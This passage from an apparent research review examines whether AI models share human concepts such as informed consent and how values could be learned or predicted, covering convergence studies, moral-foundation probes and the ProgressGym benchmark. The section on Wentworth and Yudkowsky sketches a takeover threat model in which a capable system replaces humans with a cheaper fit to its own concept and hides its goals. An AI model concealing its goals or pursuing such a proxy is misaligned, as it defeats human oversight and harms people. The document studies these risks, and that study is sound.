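The researchers also showed replays of the paths to 100 people, and asked whether each simulated person had realised that notches were passable and which goal that person preferred. In the hardest case, 70 per cent correctly answered that the person preferred pink. In the other three cases, 98 or 99 per cent identified the preferred goal. People's answers about preferences correlated at 0.97 with the joint model's inferences and at 0.76 with those of the model that inferred only rewards.

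Each correlation is based on only four cases, and the models differed mainly on one of them. Participants had also read in the instructions that people might not notice the notches, and that they always go to their preferred goal if they think they can reach it. So the experiment shows that most people can reason about someone else's concepts once they know which ones might be missing, but not that they would think of that possibility themselves.

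The joint model needs even more help, because the researchers gave it the list of possible construals. They acknowledge that a hard-coded list would clearly be insufficient in real settings. In the mazes, the observer also has every concept that the person has, and one more. When a machine learns values from people, the machine is the observer, and it may lack a concept that the people have. For example, the 1930 model might watch modern surgeons explain the risks even to patients who are eager to sign. If informed consent isn't among the explanations it can consider, it will choose the best of the others, perhaps that surgeons are afraid of lawsuits. Watching more surgeons could make it more confident in the wrong answer.

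### Which concepts can grow

These treatments make different assumptions about whether the set of concepts can change:

| Treatment | What can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| de Blanc | The agent's whole model of the world | The distinctions in its original goal, its sensors and its actions |
| Kosoy's review | The detail in the agent's hypotheses | The vague model that determines the reward |
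| Wentworth and Lorell | The other agent's hidden variables | The predictions that both agents share |
| Demski | The machine's concepts | People's authority over what counts as a better model |
| Rane and colleagues | The observer's beliefs about which construal someone is using | The list of construals |

Only Demski's proposal lets a value incorporate a distinction missing from its original statement, and it does this by consulting people again. De Blanc's agent can learn everything about patients' understanding and still pursue only their agreement.

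This is another reason for developers to teach a concept before training a model to pursue a value that depends on it. If they have already rewarded the 1930 model for obtaining agreement, they should train it on the goal again after the lessons on informed consent. A language model doesn't store its goal as a list of states and their values, so the lessons alone might change what it pursues, but none of these treatments gives a reason to expect that.

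## Whether human values need concepts that models do not have

Developers need to teach a concept before a goal that depends on it only if the model lacks the concept. Some researchers think that models trained on human writing already represent what people value, so developers only have to direct a model's goals at the right concepts. Others doubt that anyone can translate human values faithfully into the concepts a model uses, or expect translation to get harder as models become more capable. Another argument is that people keep extending their concepts to new cases, so a model that has all of people's current concepts could still lack some that they develop later.

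### Concepts that any learner would find

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, most human concepts pick out patterns that any capable learner in the same world would also find. If so, a strong AI system's ontology will contain these concepts, or at least short and reliable translations of them. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives conditions under which translation is guaranteed, while the hypothesis is an empirical claim that most human concepts do translate.

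One argument for it starts from a puzzle posed by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. As Rane and colleagues explain, the word could mean a rabbit, a stage in a rabbit's life or an undetached part of a rabbit, and each fits whatever evidence the linguist collects. Yet babies learn words from a handful of examples. Wentworth and Lorell infer that babies must do nearly all their searching for possible meanings before they hear the word.

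This shows that human learners converge, but that may be because their brains are similar. For machines, Wentworth and Lorell cite the human-like concepts that researchers find inside neural networks and the success of merging separately trained networks. That is better evidence, though most of these networks learned from things people wrote, photographed or labelled.

#### Convergence between models

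In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. To test it, researchers give two models the same items, such as pictures for one and their captions for the other, and compare which items each model represents as similar. One measure is the average overlap between nearest neighbours:

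$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

where $N_A(i)$ is the set of $k$ items closest to item $i$ in model A's internal activity, and $N_B(i)$ is the same for model B. With 1,000 items and $k=10$, two unrelated models would score about 0.01.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that several other popular measures make large models look more alike than they are. Wider models have more numbers for each item, and this raises the similarity that arises by chance. Deeper models have more layers, and researchers often report only the best-matching pair. Two models with 40 layers each offer 1,600 pairs to choose from. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the items so that pictures no longer matched their captions, found the score $c$ that shuffled data rarely exceeds, and rescaled the real score $s$:

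$$s_{\text{corrected}}=\max\left\{\frac{s-c}{1-c},\,0\right\}$$

If $c$ is 0.4, a raw score of 0.5 shrinks to 0.17. This correction removed most of the convergence on measures that compare all the items at once. The models still matched on which items were nearest neighbours, but not on the distances between items.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, replied that the agreement isn't limited to near neighbours. For each model, they linked all the items into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then compared which links two models shared. More capable models generally agreed more on this measure too, but the agreement weakened as the researchers required the lengths of the links to match more closely.

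So models' representations increasingly match in which things are related, but much less in how closely. For values, how closely may matter more. Two models could both represent informed consent as close to permission and still draw the line between the two concepts in different places. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) adds that high similarity scores may reflect shared words instead of shared meaning. For example, "The surgeon warned the patient" and "the patient warned the surgeon" contain the same words but describe different events.

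#### Convergence with people

Models could agree with one another and still differ from people. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) trained models that handle both pictures and text to match people's judgements of similarity. After training, the models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters all scored between 56 and 57 per cent. The larger ones gained less because they had started closer to human judgements.

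*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) also found that larger models came closer to people's ratings on most dimensions of meaning, but not on emotion or animacy (roughly, how alive a thing is). When the researchers compared the models with patterns of brain activity instead, size made no difference for emotion or causality. These exceptions are worrying for anyone who hopes that making models larger will give them human values, since much of what people care about involves feelings and living things.

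Even the general trend for larger models to match brain activity better is uncertain. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, describes a study that compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design. Once the researchers controlled for the number of dimensions in the models' representations, larger models matched brain activity no better than smaller ones, and training may have contributed less to the match in larger models.

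### Moral concepts in base models

Looking for moral concepts inside models gives more direct evidence. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied seven base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, along with their post-trained versions. They used a psychological theory that divides morality into the foundations of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, they calculated a direction in a model's internal activity by averaging the activity over short stories about that foundation and subtracting the average for other stories. They then measured how far the model's activity on Reddit posts lay along each direction, without showing the model the moral labels that people had given the posts.

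The directions separated the labelled posts in line with people's judgements, including in base models. Pushing a model's activity along a direction also changed its moral answers predictably. Yu and colleagues conclude that the structure emerges in pretraining and that post-training reorganises parts of it.

This is good evidence that base models represent broad moral themes and can use them, but weaker evidence that they have exact moral concepts. Posts about loyalty tend to contain words like "betrayed", so a direction could separate them from other posts without distinguishing exactly what counts as loyalty. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) tried to use a model's activity to predict the full profile of ten numbers describing how people categorise a text morally. The best linear method explained only 26 per cent of the variation for the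 best model, and 34 per cent for care and harm, the easiest foundation. Base and post-trained versions of a model showed similar patterns. These results are compatible with the earlier study, since groups of posts can differ clearly on average even when nobody can predict the profile of a single post. A non-linear method might also recover more.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tried to bring out moral judgements without giving the models any human labels. They took claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice" and had an algorithm search for the set of true and false labels that a base model found most coherent. Apart from a penalty for contradictions, the algorithm maximises

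$$\sum_i \log p(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled claims})$$

where $y_i$ is the label for claim $x_i$. A set of labels scores well if the model can predict each one from the rest.

On a sample of 2,024 everyday moral judgements, the labels matched those of human raters at least 81 per cent of the time for all four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, which had done barely better than chance when asked directly. On a second benchmark, Llama's accuracy rose from 65 to 86 per cent for common-sense morality, but only from 52 to 60 per cent for questions about which of two outcomes was more pleasant.

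This is a strong case of elicitation, because nobody told the models which answers were right. But the method works only for concepts that are already prominent in the base model, as politeness probably is, because people write about it often. It would also accept a coherent set of labels based on the wrong concept, such as agreement instead of informed consent.

### If translation fails

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth explains what follows if the natural abstraction hypothesis is false. He tries to find the one difference in belief that explains most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Wentworth's best guess is that Yudkowsky rejects the hypothesis and expects AI systems to think in concepts utterly unlike ours, at least where it matters.

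The argument, in a version that Wentworth calls oversimplified, begins with the claim that people will build AI systems that pursue goals with far more than human ability. If natural abstraction fails badly enough, a faithful translation of a human concept may be too long to fit inside such a system. Developers then can't give the system human values or make it follow instructions reliably, because it can't represent those values or what the instructions mean. If it has a goal of keeping humans around, that goal will be based on its own concept of "humans", and it may replace us with something that fits the concept and uses fewer resources. An intelligent system would also foresee that its goals will diverge from ours, which gives it a reason to hide them.

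Wentworth thinks that a 99 per cent chance of doom would be reasonable in such a world. He puts the probability that Yudkowsky is basically right on this point at about 10 to 20 per cent. If natural abstraction mostly works, he thinks the technical approaches to alignment are no longer ruled out, though he doesn't expect current training methods to direct a system reliably at whatever goal its builders choose.

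#### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he expects some overlap between AI and human concepts. For example, he wouldn't be surprised if an AI system had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects less overlap for concepts tied to action, and much less for "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. One example he gives is "easy to understand", because nothing in the environment is easy in itself, and a system that never experiences effort might have no such category. He thinks human values are "heavily reflective". He also guesses that the disagreement is more about whether machine learning can direct a system at a goal, even when its ontology contains a good translation of that goal, than about which concepts it has.

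Informed consent depends on the concept of being easy to understand, because a surgeon has to explain the risks in a way that the patient can easily follow. A language model has a reason to learn this concept even if it never experiences effort, because it can't predict what teachers, pupils and book reviewers write without some grasp of what people find difficult. Another commenter argues more generally that human values and human behaviour both depend on what goes on inside people, so a system that predicts the behaviour well should represent the values too.

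The studies of convergence partly fit Yudkowsky's distinction, because emotion is the area where larger models did not become more like people. But they fit the extreme version of the argument badly, because base models separate moral themes much as people do, which would be surprising if their concepts were utterly alien.

### Whether stronger models drift away

Present models may be a poor guide to later ones. Leo Gao argues in *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* (2023) that the more capable a model becomes, especially beyond human level, the further its ontology will diverge from ours. He also thinks models learn the wrong version of human concepts in the first place. A good fake tree can fool people, for example, and a model trained to predict what people write has to predict what they will call a tree, even when they are wrong. For that task, it is much less useful to learn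 the concept people are aiming at, which they might reach after studying more biology, if they would ever settle on one.

Feedback doesn't solve this. If a person rewards a system for cutting down a tree, the person can still be fooled by papier-mâché.

One reply is that a predictor often needs both versions. A commenter on Wentworth's essay points out that knowing the right answer to a mathematics problem helps in predicting the mistakes students will make. Gao allows that some concepts may be so widely useful that they will be easy to find even in an alien ontology, and says that a sizeable part of his remaining optimism comes from this possibility.

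*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that some kinds of concept will drift more than others. It predicts little drift in concepts of things people perceive, such as dogs and chairs, because there may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people use. It predicts a lot of drift in physics and mathematics, where people themselves keep replacing their concepts with better ones. It also describes concepts that people invent for a purpose, like "pawn". Nobody would form that concept by studying pieces of wood, because it makes sense only to someone who wants to play chess.

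Informed consent seems to be the same kind of concept as "pawn". People invented it to regulate what doctors may do, and a learner that didn't share this purpose might have no reason to form it. But a model trained on human writing can learn such concepts from people who use them, just as it can learn about chess from people who play it. The argument therefore applies mainly to purposes that people haven't yet written about.

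The evidence that larger models come closer to human judgements suggests that their concepts have not drifted away from human ones so far. It can't settle the matter, because according to the essay, concepts should become more human-like as systems approach human ability and diverge only afterwards. In mathematics, AI systems have now surpassed what people had achieved, but the strange new code in OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture could at least be translated into human terms.

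### Extending a concept by using values

Miles (2022), in *Robert Miles's Shortform*, argues that learning every concept people now have would not be enough for a model to predict how they will apply those concepts to new situations. He was responding to eliciting latent knowledge, a research programme that aims to make a model report truthfully what it knows. The programme is attractive partly because it seems to avoid teaching values. Developers would train the model on factual questions, such as whether a diamond is still on its pedestal, and people would use the answers to decide which plans to approve.

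Miles objects that plans may lead to situations so strange that people would have to revise their concepts to describe them. How people revise their concepts depends on their values, which the factual questions do not cover.

*Implications of automated ontology identification* (Flint, Shimi and Miles, 2022) develops the argument with an example from a paragliding event. The organisers distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones for legal and practical reasons. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. The organisers had several reasonable ways to adjust their categories and chose among them according to their goals.

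In a second example, a plan for surgery on a pet dog would turn its whole body into its mirror image, molecule by molecule. Every organ would look healthy, but the dog couldn't digest any food on Earth and would starve. Even if someone asks only whether the dog will be healthy, the system should not classify this outcome as healthy. A mirror-image diamond, however, is still a perfectly good diamond. To distinguish which changes matter for which things, the system needs information about what people want from dogs and diamonds.

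#### The attempt at a proof

The three also tried to turn this into a proof that no method could extend human concepts safely from a limited set of factual examples. Suppose that a method always meets two conditions. It never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and it correctly answers "yes" to at least one case that people couldn't label themselves. Let $B_0$ be the set of cases that people can confirm and $B_1$ the set that the method confirms. Every case in the combined set

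$$B'=B_0\cup B_1$$

is then correct, so developers can train on it and repeat the process. If they can always find another suitable model to train, the process stops only when it has answered every case, including cases where people would have to revise their concepts. But the original examples contained nothing about values, so where did the information come from?

Flint and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof of impossibility. Several critics answered that repeating a process can't create information, so the two guarantees are too strong to expect. Another suggested letting the system answer "ambiguous" and choose only plans whose results are clear. Someone else proposed that the system could detect when features that used to occur together no longer do, as with the visiting pilot's licence and experience, and decline to judge. Flint replied that every new case is unusual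 in some way. A diamond in a new position is harmless but a mirror-image dog is not, so deciding which differences count as unusual again requires knowledge of values.

This is a good argument against trying to learn concepts from factual questions alone. It is much weaker against language models, because their training text is full of statements about what people want, including that they want their dogs to live. The difficulty for language models is whether the values people have already expressed are enough to predict how people will judge something new.

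### Predicting values that nobody has expressed

The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that we can often infer some of a person's values from more basic ones. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom. He infers this from more basic things the cousin presumably values, such as his health. De Font-Reaulx thinks human values look hopelessly complicated only because researchers list how much people want each thing and leave out why they want it.

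On his account, the value of an outcome $o$ is its value for its own sake, $r(o)$, plus its expected effect on other things that the person values:

$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_{i}\text{Impact}(o,x_i)$$

Suppose that someone values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and that a vaccine lowers her risk from 30 to 10 per cent (the numbers are invented). The impact of being vaccinated is

$$(0.1\times-100)-(0.3\times-100)=20$$

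An observer who knows how a person feels about flu can predict that she will want the vaccine, even if nobody has ever offered her one. The same reasoning applies to new technologies and to disasters that have never happened.

De Font-Reaulx argues that some values can be inferred from others. In the reverse of the dog example, a system that knows that the owner wants the dog to live, and that the dog will starve under the plan, can infer that the owner would reject it. This doesn't contradict Miles's argument that extending concepts takes knowledge of values.

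But the formula needs a list of outcomes, which someone has to describe using concepts. It also takes the basic values $r$ as given. Informed consent is difficult for both reasons. Part of its value is instrumental, since a patient who knows the risks can refuse an operation she would regret. A model of 1930 could plausibly infer that part. But many people think a surgeon wrongs a patient by not explaining the risks, even if she would have agreed anyway. For that patient, the explanation doesn't change whether she has the operation, so most of its value has to come from $r$. If nobody had stated that value by 1930, the model would have to find it some other way, perhaps from the value people placed on being told the truth.

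De Font-Reaulx offers no experiment, and he leaves open what a system should do when a value rests on a false belief. His example is a person who values smoking only because they think it is harmless. Changes in moral concepts often involve such cases, because people realize that an old practice depended on a mistake.

### Moral concepts across the centuries

Researchers can use historical text to test whether a system could predict such changes. For *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, nearly all of it in English. For each of nine centuries, they continued pretraining two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on text from that century. The 18 resulting models stand in for people of their time. The researchers measured each model's values with 5,104 questions, grouped into 19 dimensions covering moral rules, values and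 views of the world.

They then set three tasks for a separate AI model that learns from the historical ones. The tasks were to keep up with values as they changed, to predict later values, and to interact with a historical model and influence how its values developed. One approach trained the separate model on each century's preferences as they arrived. Another projected the trend in earlier preferences one or two centuries ahead and trained the model on the result.

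The researchers combined these approaches with two standard methods of training on preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a second model to score responses, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on pairs of better and worse responses. The table gives the scores for predicting later values, where higher is better:

| Approach | Starting point for each century | RLHF | DPO |
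|---|---|---|---|
| Follow current values | Previous century's model | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| Follow current values | Original model | 16.8 | 31.3 |
| Extend the trend one century | Previous century's model | 5.1 | 31.3 |
| Extend the trend one century | Original model | 27.2 | 31.0 |
| Extend the trend two centuries | Previous century's model | 18.1 | 30.1 |
| Extend the trend two centuries | Original model | 29.5 | 29.8 |

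Extending the trend worked best with RLHF. With DPO, which was the better method overall, following current values worked at least as well as extending the trend. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and report that the historical models reflected the values of their periods only to a limited extent. The results do not suggest that extending a trend reliably predicts moral change.

The design also cannot show how a new moral concept arises, for two reasons. First, Llama 3 had already learned from modern text, so even the thirteenth-century model started with modern concepts, and further training may only have made it use them less. Second, the 19 dimensions are the same for every century, so a concept that people invented in a later century has no dimension of its own. If the twentieth-century model gave more weight to informed consent, this could appear only as a change in its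 answers about something else.

Vintage models would avoid the first problem. A developer could describe the Brooklyn cancer experiment to a model whose training data ends in 1930 and ask whether people would later condemn it, and why. If the model gave the right reason without any lessons on informed consent, that would support de Font-Reaulx's claim in an important case. If it couldn't, the developer could give it those lessons to test whether training can supply what was missing.

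None of the studies described here taught a model a value concept that the researchers had first shown to be absent. Yu and colleagues examined moral concepts that the base models already had, Alizadeh and colleagues brought out judgements that the models could already make, and Qiu and colleagues started with models already trained on modern text.
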